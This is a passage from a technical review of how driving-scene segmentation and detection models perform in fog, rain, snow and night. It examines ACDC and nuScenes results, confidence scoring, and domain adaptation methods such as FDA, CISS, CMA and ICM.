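| Sidewalk | 57.6 / 77.4 | 20.8 / 75.9 | 29.8 / 77.4 | 32.6 / 70.9 |
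| Terrain (such as grass) | 44.1 / 74.6 | 16.1 / 30.3 | 32.8 / 50.8 | 4.1 / 47.0 |
| Building | 61.5 / 88.8 | 50.4 / 85.0 | 82.3 / 93.9 | 71.3 / 90.1 |
| Vegetation | 76.0 / 87.7 | 42.9 / 76.1 | 88.7 / 94.2 | 77.8 / 92.0 |
| Traffic sign | 54.5 / 71.7 | 23.0 / 54.4 | 55.6 / 75.9 | 54.4 / 74.5 |
| Sky | 90.0 / 98.2 | 6.6 / 84.2 | 97.2 / 98.6 | 87.0 / 97.6 |
| Person | 9.6 / 53.5 | 19.2 / 67.4 | 36.7 / 70.8 | 25.1 / 78.2 |
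| Bicycle | 37.5 / 40.1 | 13.7 / 49.8 | 40.0 / 66.1 | 31.2 / 69.4 |
| Truck | 35.1 / 69.3 | 0.9 / 8.3 | 51.7 / 67.7 | 39.5 / 61.7 |

Sakaridis and colleagues offer explanations for several of the low scores of the models trained on ACDC. They did not test these explanations experimentally, but some of their other results help to judge them. The most useful result comes from giving the models the annotators' invalid mask. Every pixel that people could not recognise then counts as correctly marked invalid, and the remaining errors are on pixels that people could recognise. Some of the rise in score is automatic, so the useful evidence is how the rise differs between classes and conditions.

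Road and sidewalk score lowest in snow, at 91.9 and 70.9. Sakaridis and colleagues attribute this to the model confusing the two, which look alike under snow. This is a plausible conjecture, but they don't report how often the model mistook one for the other. The explanation also fits only the model trained on snow. The source-only model does slightly better on sidewalks in snow than in rain, and does worst at night.

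The five source-only networks fail much more clearly on terrain. They all score between 0.0 and 4.1 on it in snow, probably because they learned from Cityscapes images to recognise terrain as grass and soil. DeepLabv3+ reaches 47.0 when trained on labelled snow images.

Classes with small objects have their lowest scores in fog. The person class scores 53.5, compared with 67.4 to 78.2 in the other conditions, and bicycles score 40.1. Riders also score lowest in fog, but only 1.3 points below their score in rain. The suggested cause is that fog lowers the contrast of distant people, who already cover few pixels. Sakaridis and colleagues didn't compare scores by distance or object size.

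Another possible cause is that the fog images contain fewer people to learn from. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, count 238 people in 490 ACDC fog images and 829 in 487 night images. This can't be the only cause, though, because all five networks trained on Cityscapes also have their lowest person scores in fog. The invalid mask raises the person score by 10 points in fog and by 1 to 3 points in the other conditions, so fog seems to hide people from both annotators and models.

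**Night.** Buildings, vegetation, signs and sky score lower at night than in any other condition. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that these often have little or no light on them, and the scores with the mask support this explanation for every class except signs. With the mask, sky rises from 84.2 to 98.5, vegetation from 76.1 to 92.7 and buildings from 85.0 to 91.5, all within the range of the other conditions. Signs rise only from 54.4 to 62.5, still at least 13 points below their scores in other conditions. Many of the errors on signs must therefore occur where a person can recognise the sign. Headlight glare or the small size of the signs may cause these errors.

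At night, four of the five source-only networks score below 3% on the sky class, and DeepLabv3+ scores 6.6%. They learned from daytime images, in which the sky is bright. Training with night labels mostly fixes this, and for DeepLabv3+ the improvement on sky alone adds 4 points to the mIoU.

DeepLabv3+ scores 8.3 on trucks when trained and tested on night images, and more than 60 in each of the other conditions. If it scored as well on trucks at night as it does in rain, its night mIoU would rise by 3 points. The score is probably low because the night images contain so few trucks. Mahin and colleagues count 22 labelled trucks in ACDC's night images and 401 in its fog images. Training on all four conditions together, which gave the model many more trucks, raised its score on trucks at night to 24.7. That supports the explanation, but 24.7 is still low. Trucks may also be harder to recognise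 in the dark, or the test images may contain so few that one or two mistakes change the score substantially.

### The confidence test

ACDC also has a version of the Dark Zurich test for models that can mark pixels as invalid. It uses the average UIoU (AUIoU), for which the organisers calculate UIoU at many confidence thresholds between 0 and 1 and take the mean. Sakaridis and colleagues compared softmax confidence, the same class probability as on Dark Zurich, with a constant confidence of 100%, which never marks anything invalid, and with the annotators' mask. These are the results for DeepLabv3+:

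| Confidence | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Softmax | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| Annotators' mask | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

The score is lower with the model's own confidence than with no confidence estimate. The same is true of RefineNet in every condition. DeepLabv2 scores half a point higher with softmax confidence at night and the same in snow, but the snow result may be a copying mistake, because the scores for all 19 classes are identical in the two tables. Sakaridis and colleagues also used the annotators' masks to train a network with a separate output for invalid regions. It scored 52.0, compared with 53.0 for constant confidence.

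The ACDC paper concludes that softmax is a poor measure of confidence, but averaging UIoU over confidence thresholds probably explains part of the result. Suppose a class covers 1,000 pixels, all of them recognisable. A model labels 900 of them correctly, makes no false positives and has a confidence of 90% on every pixel, which matches its accuracy. UIoU is 90% at thresholds up to 0.9 and zero above that, where every pixel is treated as invalid, so the average is 81%. A constant confidence of 100% would give an average of 90%, even though it would overstate the model's accuracy.

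A model therefore scores higher on AUIoU if it is fully confident wherever a person could recognise the scene, even where the model is often wrong. On Dark Zurich, softmax confidence raised scores by 2 to 3 points at the best threshold. This doesn't contradict the AUIoU result, because AUIoU averages over all thresholds and a car would use only one.

Based on the mask, a perfect estimate of the invalid region could add 8 points to DeepLabv3+'s score at night, 4 in fog and 1.5 in both rain and snow. The 2022 ACDC Challenge had a separate track for this task, which Matej Grcić won, according to his faculty at the University of Zagreb, FER.

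### Object detection

Detectors also do worst at night, but the other conditions rank differently than they do for segmentation. Mahin and colleagues trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC without adaptation. They scored four classes and counted a box as correct if its IoU with the true box was above 0.5. Compared with clear BDD100K images, mAP fell by a relative 0 to 3% in fog, 16 to 24% in snow, 19 to 35% in rain and 50 to 63% at night.

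The night result depends heavily on a few large vehicles. These are the scores of YOLO11m, the best of the five detectors on clear images:

| Class | Objects in the night images | Clear BDD100K | ACDC fog | ACDC night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2,000 | 83.1 | 82.6 | 65.2 |
| Person | 829 | 63.9 | 57.3 | 41.8 |
| Bus | 57 | 62.3 | 69.3 | 13.9 |
| Truck | 22 | 63.4 | 65.9 | 5.7 |
| Mean | | 68.2 | 68.8 | 31.7 |

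The mean falls by 36.5 points at night, and 26.5 of those points come from the 79 buses and trucks. The relative losses for cars and people, where the evidence is much better, are 22% and 35%, which are still serious but well below the 54% for the mean. Mahin and colleagues conclude that buses are the class most sensitive to bad weather, but this seems premature with only 23 buses in fog and 57 at night. Their rain result is also uncertain because they list 1,661 rain images, while ACDC has only about 1,000 labelled rain images.

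Rare classes also affect comparisons between methods. In *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2026), a new detection method beats a rival by 9.5 points in rain. Riders and trucks, two of the eight classes, account for 6.5 of those points.

Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, also found that fog hardly hurts detectors. A detector trained on all of ACDC's conditions had an AP of 53.0 in fog, 47.0 in snow, 36.1 in rain, 32.3 on clear images and 25.6 at night. Fog itself can't make cars easier to detect, so the objects in the fog images must be easier for some other reason. One possibility is that fog hides distant cars from annotators too, and a car without a label can't count as missed. Comparing each fog image with its clear counterpart doesn't settle the question,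 because the two show different traffic. The fog recordings may also come from roads with simpler traffic.

Segmentation scores for people are lowest in fog, but detection scores for people are lower at night than in fog. Mahin and colleagues used different models and images, so the results don't necessarily conflict. The metrics also differ, since a detection box that is slightly too large can still pass the overlap threshold, while a blurred outline directly lowers a small person's IoU in segmentation.

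They also measured calibration error, the average difference between a detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that are right. It stayed below 0.03 for the three YOLO models in all conditions. For DETR, a transformer, it rose from 0.44 on clear images to 0.58 at night. A low value is only partly reassuring because the measure leaves out the objects a detector misses.

### Training on one condition and testing on another

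Sakaridis and colleagues trained a separate DeepLabv3+ on each of ACDC's conditions and tested each model on all four. The scores are mIoU:

| Trained on | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
| ACDC fog | 68.7 | 40.7 | 63.5 | 59.1 |
| ACDC night | 58.5 | 59.2 | 55.6 | 49.6 |
| ACDC rain | 65.2 | 46.0 | 73.5 | 63.5 |
| ACDC snow | 59.2 | 38.0 | 69.3 | 70.5 |

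The ACDC paper concludes that what a model learns from night images carries over better to the other conditions than the reverse. The model trained on night images scores 49.6 to 58.5 in fog, rain and snow, while the models trained on those conditions score only 38.0 to 46.0 at night.

The night images are harder for every model, including the one trained on them, so it makes more sense to compare each model with the one trained on the condition being tested. At night, the fog, rain and snow models score on average 17.6 points less than the night model. In fog, rain and snow, the night model scores 16.3 points less than the models trained on those conditions, which is almost the same gap. The night model has the lowest score of the four ACDC models in fog, in rain and in snow. The rain model transfers best, with an average of 58.2 in the three conditions it was not trained on, compared with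 54.6 for the night model.

Training on all four conditions together usually beats training on one. A single HRNet trained on all four scores 75.0, while separate HRNets for each condition have a combined score of 70.9. The joint model had four times as many training images as each separate one, so this doesn't show that variety helps more than quantity. Much of the gain comes from rare classes. In rain, buses and trains account for 3.7 points of HRNet's 5.0-point improvement.

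*LiDSeg* (2026), which presents a newer segmentation model, reports the same pattern. Joint training works best, models trained on fog, rain or snow transfer well to the other two, and night remains the hardest condition, with an mIoU of 54.9 to 56.0. The paper's explanation is that fog, rain and snow all scatter and weaken light similarly across the colour channels. This is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't explain why the rain model scores 46.0 at night, far above the Cityscapes model.

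### Camera, roads and severity

Cityscapes and ACDC were both recorded in central Europe, but with different cameras. *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* (2025) names both the camera and the environment as part of the shift between them. The ACDC team mounted the GoPro behind the windshield in some conditions and outside it in others, so reflections or drops on the glass may affect only some conditions.

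The numbers of trucks and people in the traffic also differ between conditions. A model may do better in fog than at night partly because of where the researchers recorded the fog images.

Two results suggest that weather and darkness cause only part of the source-only loss. DeepLabv3+ scores 40.7 at night after training on ACDC's fog images and 25.0 after training on Cityscapes, although neither training set contains night images. RefineNet's score in snow rises from 43.3 to 53.8 after GCMA adapts it to Dark Zurich's night scenes. Both higher scores came from models that had trained on GoPro images of Swiss roads, but learning to handle low contrast may also have helped.

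Shapiro and colleagues come closest to removing the camera and the country from the comparison. They took REIN, a segmentation model built on a large pre-trained network, trained it on Cityscapes and then fine-tuned it on ACDC's labelled clear images. A second version also trained on the adverse images. The mIoU scores on the validation images are:

| Fine-tuned on | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
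|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC clear images | 78.6 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 57.8 |
| ACDC clear and adverse images | 78.8 | 85.5 | 82.4 | 82.5 | 62.1 |

On images from the same camera and country, the first model does about as well in rain and snow as in clear weather, better in fog, and much worse at night. Training on labelled night images closes 4 points of the 21-point gap between clear weather and night, so most of the gap comes from night images being hard even for a model trained on them. Training on labelled snow images adds nearly 6 points, although the first model already does about as well in snow as in clear weather.

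These numbers don't apply to the networks of 2021. REIN's pre-training may well have included a lot of fog and snow, and there are only about 100 validation images per condition. A better test would be to train DeepLabv3+ on ACDC's clear images, which the 2025 revision labels, and see how much of its accuracy loss remains.

The researchers chose severe recordings, so none of these scores measures how much worse a model does on an average wet or foggy day. A model that scores 50.0 on ACDC's rain images might do considerably better in drizzle.

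## How much of the loss on ACDC has been recovered since 2021

Since 2021, many groups have trained a model on labelled Cityscapes images, usually adapted it with unlabelled ACDC images, and tested it on ACDC. In 2021, DeepLabv2 scored 38.0 without adaptation and 45.7 with the best adaptation method. By 2026, the highest score without ACDC labels was 75.7. More than half of the rise from 38.0 comes from better networks, which score much higher in bad weather even without adaptation.

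The scores below are mIoU on ACDC's 2,000 test images unless marked as validation scores.

### The first eight methods

DeepLabv2 scored 65.1 on Cityscapes and 38.0 on ACDC. Sakaridis and colleagues used eight methods to adapt it to ACDC's 1,600 unlabelled training images. Six of them lowered its ACDC score to between 32.7 and 37.7. CLAN raised it to 39.0 and FDA (Fourier domain adaptation) to 45.7. Training on labels for 100 ACDC images gave a score of 47.1.

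Several of the methods that failed, including AdaptSegNet, ADVENT and BDL, had also gained little on Dark Zurich. They are adversarial, meaning that they train against a second network that learns to tell the two datasets apart. In their later paper on CISS, Sakaridis and colleagues argue that this fails because the two datasets show different streets, so the second network can't separate a difference in weather from a difference in what is on the road.

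FDA avoids this problem by changing the training images. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The longest waves carry overall brightness and colour, while the phases carry most of the outlines. FDA works in three steps:

1. It takes one Cityscapes image and one ACDC image.
2. It replaces the amplitudes of the longest waves in the Cityscapes image with those from the ACDC image.
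3. It keeps all the phases and the other amplitudes, and converts the waves back into an image.

The result is an image of a German street with roughly the light and colours of a Swiss street at night or in fog. The human labels still fit because the outlines of objects haven't moved. FDA can't add snow to a sidewalk or glare to a headlight, which probably limits how much it can help.

FDA closed 45% of the gap between the source-only score and the score of 55.3 that a fully supervised DeepLabv2 reached. When Sakaridis and colleagues adapted a separate model to each condition, FDA closed 67% of the gap in rain, 46% at night, 40% in snow and 32% in fog. The ACDC paper calls the best recovery "only a small portion", which seems harsh for FDA but fair for the other seven methods.

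### Transformers and self-training

The next big gain came without training on ACDC images. In *BTSeg*, Künzel, Hilsmann and Eisert (2023) trained SegFormer, a transformer, on Cityscapes alone. It scored 50.7 on ACDC when trained at half resolution and 59.3 at full resolution. The full-resolution model beats the DeepLabv2 trained on all of ACDC's labels.

HRNet scored 80.4 on Cityscapes and 35.3 on ACDC. A slightly smaller SegFormer scored about the same on Cityscapes, 81.0 according to *LiDSeg*, so better accuracy in clear weather can't explain SegFormer's higher score on ACDC. Something about the transformer or its pre-training makes it far less sensitive to weather and light.

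Bruggemann, Sakaridis and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross-Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation*, report almost the same score for the unadapted SegFormer, 59.4, and break it down by condition. The adapted models in this table all use SegFormer's encoder, the part of the network that extracts features from the image:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
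|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, source-only | 60.7 | 45.5 | 64.3 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| DAFormer | 53.2 | 45.8 | 62.9 | 56.7 | 55.4 |
| HRDA | 69.9 | 53.1 | 73.6 | 69.5 | 68.0 |
| MIC | 71.1 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 70.4 |
| CISS | 68.7 | 58.2 | 74.3 | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| CMA, with clear partner images | 65.5 | 61.3 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 69.1 |
| HRNet, with ACDC labels | 74.7 | 65.3 | 77.7 | 76.3 | 75.0 |

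DAFormer, HRDA, MIC and CISS all rely on self-training. A "teacher", a slowly changing average of the model's recent versions, labels the ACDC images. The training program pastes regions from labelled Cityscapes images into them, and the model learns from the mixed images. The teacher's labels count for less when it is confident about only a few pixels. Images with rare classes appear more often in training.

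DAFormer scores 4 points below the unadapted full-resolution SegFormer. It trains at a lower resolution, so the half-resolution SegFormer, at 50.7, is probably the fairer baseline. But resolution doesn't explain the whole gap. From the unadapted model to DAFormer, IoU falls from 85.7% to 58.4% for road, from 84.1% to 51.3% for sky and from 55.7% to 30.0% for traffic lights. These three classes more than account for the 4 points. In snow, IoU for road falls from 82.0% to 38.1%, probably because self-training reinforces mistakes. If the teacher mislabels a snowy road, the model learns the wrong label and passes it back to the teacher.

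HRDA combines a large section of the image at low resolution for context with a smaller section at high resolution for detail. It scores 12.6 points higher than DAFormer, and about half of that gain comes from road, sky, traffic lights and buses. MIC hides parts of each ACDC image and trains the model to label them from their surroundings.

CISS returns to the idea behind FDA. It gives the encoder each image twice, once as recorded and once in the style of the other dataset, and penalises any difference between the two sets of features:

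loss = error on Cityscapes labels + error on the teacher's labels + λ₁ × D(Cityscapes image, restyled copy) + λ₂ × D(ACDC image, restyled copy)

Here D is the average squared difference between the features, and λ₁ and λ₂ set its weight. Unlike the adversarial methods, CISS compares two versions of the same street. On the validation images, HRDA alone averaged 64.1 over three runs. Training it on FDA-styled Cityscapes images gave 65.7, and CISS gave 68.2. HRDA's runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, so the small differences between MIC, CISS and CMA on the test images are weak evidence of which is best.

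With the old DeepLabv2 network, CISS scores 47.2, only 1.5 points more than FDA and about what training on 100 labelled images achieves. More than 90% of the gap between FDA's 45.7 and the 2023 scores of around 70 therefore depended on the new networks and the training methods built around them.

### Learning from clear images of the same road

ACDC pairs its adverse images with clear ones taken in the same place with the same camera model. The clear images were taken in conditions like those in Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can usually label them better than the adverse ones. MGCDA already used such pairs and raised RefineNet's score from 43.7 to 48.7.

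Refign raises DAFormer's score from 55.4 to 65.5 by correcting the teacher's labels with warped predictions for the clear images. IoU rises from 58.4% to 89.5% on road and from 51.3% to 95.7% on sky, so the clear images seem to prevent most of the damage from DAFormer's self-training.

CMA (contrastive model adaptation), the method that Bruggemann and colleagues propose, uses the pairs to change the features instead of the labels. It starts from a model trained on Cityscapes and needs no further access to the Cityscapes images. A separate network aligns the two views, and CMA divides them into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. For each adverse patch, it calculates

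loss = −log [exp(a·p/τ) / (exp(a·p/τ) + Σ exp(a·n/τ))]

The vector a describes the adverse patch, p describes the same place in the clear image, and each n describes some other adverse patch. The product a·p measures how similar the two vectors are, from −1 to 1, and τ is 0.3 for ACDC. With only one other patch, the loss is 0.07 if a has a similarity of 0.9 with p and 0.1 with n, and 2.73 if those similarities are swapped. Training therefore makes the vector for a snowy sidewalk more similar to the vector for the same sidewalk without snow, and less similar to those for other snowy surfaces. In practice, CMA compares each patch with 65,536 others.

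Cars and pedestrians differ between the two drives, so CMA gives less weight to pixels where the alignment network has low confidence and drops patches with an average confidence below 0.2.

Pairing the clear images improves the score more than just adding them. On the validation images, the unadapted SegFormer scores 56.6. Self-training with a penalty for uncertain predictions raises this to 60.1, and mixing in the clear images without pairing them raises it to 60.3. The contrastive loss, which uses the pairs, raises it to 67.2.

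On the test images, CMA helps most with classes whose appearance changes with the conditions. Its IoU on terrain in snow is 29.4%, compared with 5.2% before adaptation and 8.8% for MIC. At night, its IoU on sky rises from 6.6% to 78.4%. CMA also raises DeepLabv2's score from 39.5 to 50.4. That is higher than the 49.3 that Sakaridis and colleagues got from 200 labelled images, and it closes about 70% of the gap to full supervision.

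Künzel and colleagues reached 70.5 with a simpler loss that makes the features of the two images agree without comparing them with other patches. They also trained on labels that another Cityscapes model produced for the clear images.

All these methods need a second drive along the same route in good weather. The extra drive is much cheaper than labelling, but a carmaker couldn't use these methods on a random collection of foggy photos.

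### Large pretrained networks

Many newer methods start from foundation models. Retraining all their weights on a few thousand Cityscapes images could erase some of what they learned about other weather in pretraining. Rein therefore leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small number of added parameters that adjust the features between layers. SoMA splits the pretrained weights into components and trains only the weakest ones.

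Bai, Zhuge and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation*, propose SIFR, which combines two unchanged networks. One of them, CLIP, learned from images with text, and the other, DINOv2, from images alone. Like FDA, SIFR treats the low frequencies as the part that varies most with weather and light. It subtracts their mean from the features and divides by their standard deviation. None of the models in their comparison trained on ACDC images:

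| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNet (2021) | 64.3 | 24.3 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| Rein (2024) | 79.5 | 55.9 | 72.5 | 70.6 |
| FADA (2024) | 80.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 | 73.5 |
| SIFR (2026) | 83.7 | 57.9 | 74.2 | 75.3 |

In fog, Rein and SIFR score higher than the HRNet that trained on ACDC's labels. But Bai and colleagues don't say whether these scores are from the validation or test images, and the difference can be large. At night, LiDSeg, which trains with ACDC labels, scores between 54.9 and 56.0 on the validation images, depending on the network, and 64.6 on the test images. Rein's 55.9 at night is therefore similar to LiDSeg's score if it comes from the validation images, but 8.7 points lower if it comes from the test images.

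Most of SIFR's accuracy comes from the pretrained networks. On two datasets of more ordinary driving, it averages 73.0 with its frequency modules and 70.9 without them.

*ICM* (intra-class mixing) reports the highest score with adaptation, 75.7. It replaces patches where the model's confidence is low with pixels from patches of the same class, in the same image, where its confidence is high. For example, a clearly visible piece of sidewalk might replace one covered in slush. The model must then predict the same labels as before.

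ICM scores 1.9 points higher than WA2Net, the best earlier method in its comparison, but the two use different networks. ICM builds on MIC with DINOv3, a newer pretrained network. MIC with DINOv3 scores about 74 without ICM, close to WA2Net's 73.8, and ICM adds 1.3 to 2 points. The same comparison lists HALO (71.9) as unsupervised, although HALO uses active learning, in which annotators label selected target pixels.

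The rise from 38.0 to 75.7 therefore breaks down roughly as follows:

| Change | Gain | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, source-only | | 38.0 |
| SegFormer instead of DeepLabv2 | 21.4 | 59.4 |
| Adaptation with MIC | 11.0 | 70.4 |
| DINOv3 instead of SegFormer's encoder | about 4 | about 74 |
| ICM | 1.3 to 2 | 75.7 |

A different order could change the shares somewhat, but the two changes of network would probably still account for most of the gain.

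Fully supervised models have improved too. *LiDSeg* lists 77.3 for Mask2Former and 78.4 for ViT-Adapter, so in its comparison the best score without ACDC labels is within 3 points of the best score with them. The gap for any one network may be larger, since DINOv3 would presumably also score higher with ACDC's labels. Comparing its adapted score with that of an older supervised network makes the adaptation look more effective than it is.

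### Night is still the hardest condition

Every model in the two condition tables above scores lowest at night. HRNet, trained with ACDC labels, scores 11 points lower at night than it does on average in fog, rain and snow. The gap is also 11 points for MIC and 8.5 for CMA. Because HRNet has this gap even with ACDC labels, a large part of the remaining loss at night is not due to a failure of adaptation.

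One failure that looks fixable is poor recognition of the sky at night. DAFormer and HRDA have an IoU of 0.0% on night sky, CISS 2.6% and MIC 8.3%. If MIC recognised night sky as well as CMA does, its night score would rise from 60.1 to 63.8, close to the supervised HRNet's 65.3.

Adapting to a different set of night images also helps. Sakaridis and colleagues adapted models to Dark Zurich and then tested them on the night images of ACDC. CISS scored 62.1, compared with 58.2 when adapted to ACDC itself. The whole difference comes from sky, where its IoU was 76.4% instead of 2.6%. HRDA and MIC also did better after adapting to Dark Zurich.

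Training on the target dataset isn't always best. One possible reason is that a model adapting to all four conditions at once learns to expect bright skies, since most of the daytime images have them. Another is that Dark Zurich has six times as many night images for training as ACDC.

*ICM* gives no test scores by condition, so the method's performance at night is unclear. Its IoU on sky is 77.4% over all conditions, compared with 95.2% for CMA, and the paper suggests that the method may be less effective in severe darkness, where sky and vegetation look alike.

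### New streets and mixed weather

After several years of work on ACDC, the gains may be specific to that dataset and not carry over to bad weather elsewhere. Bruggemann and colleagues therefore built ACG (adverse-condition generalization), a test set of 922 images from Europe and North America. They went through 15,173 labelled images from WildDash2, BDD100K, Foggy Zurich and Foggy Driving, and removed those with unreliable labels or places that also appear in ACDC. None of the rain images showed a train, so they added three from the web that did.

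ACG has 121 fog, 225 rain, 276 snow and 300 night images. The night group includes rainy and snowy nights, which ACDC doesn't have. The adapted models in this table trained on ACDC and had no further training for ACG:

| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All of ACG | All of ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer, source-only | 54.1 | 28.0 | 47.6 | 41.3 | 40.2 | 59.3 |
| DAFormer | 52.6 | 21.5 | 47.5 | 33.6 | 40.1 | 55.4 |
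| HRDA | 60.0 | 27.1 | 56.2 | 43.3 | 48.9 | 68.0 |
| Refign | 54.2 | 37.8 | 56.2 | 49.3 | 48.1 | 65.5 |
| CMA | 59.7 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 51.3 | 69.1 |
| BTSeg | 61.4 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 50.4 | 51.8 | 70.5 |

All the models score 15 to 19 points lower on ACG than on ACDC. None of the adapted models loses more than the unadapted SegFormer, so their gains don't seem to come merely from learning the peculiarities of ACDC.

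Night is an exception. HRDA beats the unadapted SegFormer by 7.6 points on ACDC's night images but is 0.9 points worse on ACG's. CMA keeps most of its lead over SegFormer, which is 15.8 points on ACDC and 12.0 on ACG. Among these models, the ones that learned from clear partner images do much better at night in new places.

We can't use these scores to measure how much harder a rainy night is than a dry one, because Bruggemann and colleagues score all night images together, and many images in ACG also come from other countries and cameras.

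### Clear and adverse images of the same roads

The clear partner images can be used to estimate how much of the remaining loss is due to weather. The code page for CISS lists 69.6 on ACDC's adverse test images and 78.1 on clear images from ACDC. Both sets were taken in Switzerland with a GoPro, rather than in Germany with Cityscapes' camera, so if the same model produced both scores, neither change can explain the 8.5-point difference. The change of place and camera also seems to lower this model's score only a little, because 78.1 isn't far below what good networks score on Cityscapes itself.

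CISS scores 4 points below 78.1 in rain, 8.5 below in snow, 9 below in fog and 20 below at night. The drop at night is close to the 21 points that Shapiro and colleagues found for a version of Rein trained on ACDC's clear images.

Another experiment suggests that place and camera matter less than weather. Bruggemann and colleagues adapted a Cityscapes model to the clear partner images first and then to the adverse ones. For both methods they tried, this scored about 1 point higher on the validation images than adapting directly to the adverse ones. If the change of place and camera were a large obstacle, adapting to the clear images first should have helped more, although the methods may have been bad at overcoming that change.

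The 8.5 points are not a clean measure of the effect of weather, for several reasons:

- CISS had already adapted to ACDC, so the difference is what remains after adaptation. The original loss from weather was probably larger, and so was the loss from place and camera. An unadapted model's scores on both sets would be more informative.
- The camera's position changed with the weather: outside the windshield for the clear and night recordings, behind the glass in fog, rain and snow. Only the comparison between clear weather and night avoids this difference.
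- The traffic differs. CISS has an IoU of 60.6% on buses in fog, while HRDA has 88.3%. This rare class alone accounts for 1.5 points of the fog score.
- The adverse score includes the unclear pixels that annotators labelled with the help of the clear images, and the clear images have few areas that are equally hard.
- The 2025 revision of ACDC has labels for only 1,503 clear images, so the clear set can't match the 2,000 adverse test images one for one.

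## nuScenes detectors in Boston, Singapore, rain and darkness

Caesar and colleagues recorded nuScenes in Boston and Singapore with two Renault Zoe electric cars that had the same sensor layout. Traffic keeps right in Boston and left in Singapore, and the cities also differ in their buildings, plants, vehicles and road markings. Researchers can therefore use nuScenes to test how well a model works in a distant city with almost no change of sensors. Cityscapes and ACDC do not allow this test because both come from central Europe.

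### Where the scenes come from

Each car carried six cameras, five radars and a lidar, with a combined 360-degree view. Caesar and colleagues hand-picked 1,000 scenes, each 20 seconds long, from 15 hours of driving. They looked for dense traffic, construction sites, rare objects such as ambulances, and dangerous situations such as jaywalking. They also chose some scenes to vary the place, weather and light. Scores on nuScenes therefore apply to slow, crowded city driving (the cars averaged 16 km/h) and not to an average trip.

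Annotators drew 3D boxes on two frames per second, called keyframes. Of the roughly 40,000 keyframes, 55% come from Boston and 45% from three districts of Singapore: One North (21.5%), Queenstown (13.5%) and Holland Village (10%). Rain scenes make up 19.4% of the keyframes and night scenes 11.6%.

The night scenes are all from Singapore. Man, Gui and Wang (2023), in *DualCross*, a paper on adapting camera models, point out that the Boston data was recorded only in daytime. Jaritz, Vu and colleagues (2019), in *xMUDA*, a paper on adapting camera and lidar models together, list the number of keyframes by city and by time of day. Combining the two gives this breakdown of the official training and validation sets:

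| | Training | Validation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, day | 15,695 | 3,090 | 18,785 |
| Singapore, day | 9,050 | 2,327 | 11,377 |
| Singapore, night | 3,385 | 602 | 3,987 |

About 26% of the Singapore keyframes were recorded at night, whereas the Boston scenes are all from daytime. A model trained in Boston and tested in Singapore is therefore tested on night scenes that were absent from its training data, as well as on a new city. This problem does not arise when a model is trained in Singapore and tested in Boston.

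### Detectors trained on both cities

Caesar and colleagues trained three detectors on the whole training set and scored them on parts of the validation set. The numbers are relative changes in mAP compared with the whole validation set:

| Detector | Sensor | Singapore | Rain | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFT | Camera | −6% | −10% | −55% |
| MonoDIS | Camera | −8% | +3% | −58% |
| PointPillars | Lidar | −1% | −6% | −36% |

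The drops in Singapore look small partly because each detector's score there is compared with its average over the whole validation set, and Singapore provides 49% of that set's keyframes. If mAP averaged evenly over keyframes, a Singapore score 8% below the average would be about 15% below the Boston score.

Some of that difference comes from darkness. Night scenes make up 21% of the Singapore keyframes in the validation set. By the same rough calculation, MonoDIS would score only 2 or 3% lower in Singapore by day than in Boston, and the other two detectors would score slightly higher than in Boston. The calculation probably overstates the effect of darkness, because night scenes contain few objects and so count for less in the mAP than their share of keyframes suggests. Caesar and colleagues instead attribute the drop to differences in how objects look and how often each class appears,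 and both explanations may be partly right.

The comparison shows whether Singapore is harder than Boston for a detector trained on both cities. The detectors had trained on 12,435 labelled keyframes from Singapore, often from the same roads as the test scenes, so the results can't show how they would perform in a new city.

#### Rain

The small average loss in rain is also limited evidence that the detectors can handle rain. They had trained on rain scenes, and nuScenes counts a scene as rainy if there are raindrops on the windshield, even if the rain has stopped. The loss in a downpour could therefore still be large. MonoDIS scored 3% higher in rain, presumably because those scenes are easier in some other way.

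#### Night

All three detectors lose much of their mAP at night. Darkness can't be the only cause, because PointPillars loses 36% even though it relies on lidar, which hardly depends on daylight.

Caesar and colleagues note that night scenes have very few objects and that poorly visible objects are harder to annotate. The scoring rule could magnify the effect of having so few objects, because a class gets an AP of zero if the detector never finds more than 10% of its objects. Missing a handful of buses or trailers at night could therefore lower the score by several points. The sample is also small. At two keyframes per second, its 602 keyframes cover about 15 scenes, or five minutes of driving.

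PointPillars gives a rough idea of how much of the drop comes from these other causes. It keeps 64% of its mAP at night, while OFT keeps 45% and MonoDIS 42%. If the other causes also lower the camera detectors' mAP by 36%, darkness itself would lower what remains by another 30% for OFT and 34% for MonoDIS. Those losses are still serious, but much smaller than the total drops of 55% and 58%.

### Labelling lidar points in a new city

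To measure the effect of a new city, researchers have to keep one city out of the labelled training data. Jaritz and colleagues did this for 3D semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every lidar point. nuScenes had only bounding-box labels at the time, so they gave each point the class of the box around it and labelled all other points as background. They merged the object classes into vehicles, pedestrians, bikes and traffic boundaries (cones and barriers) because some classes have very few objects in the smaller test sets.

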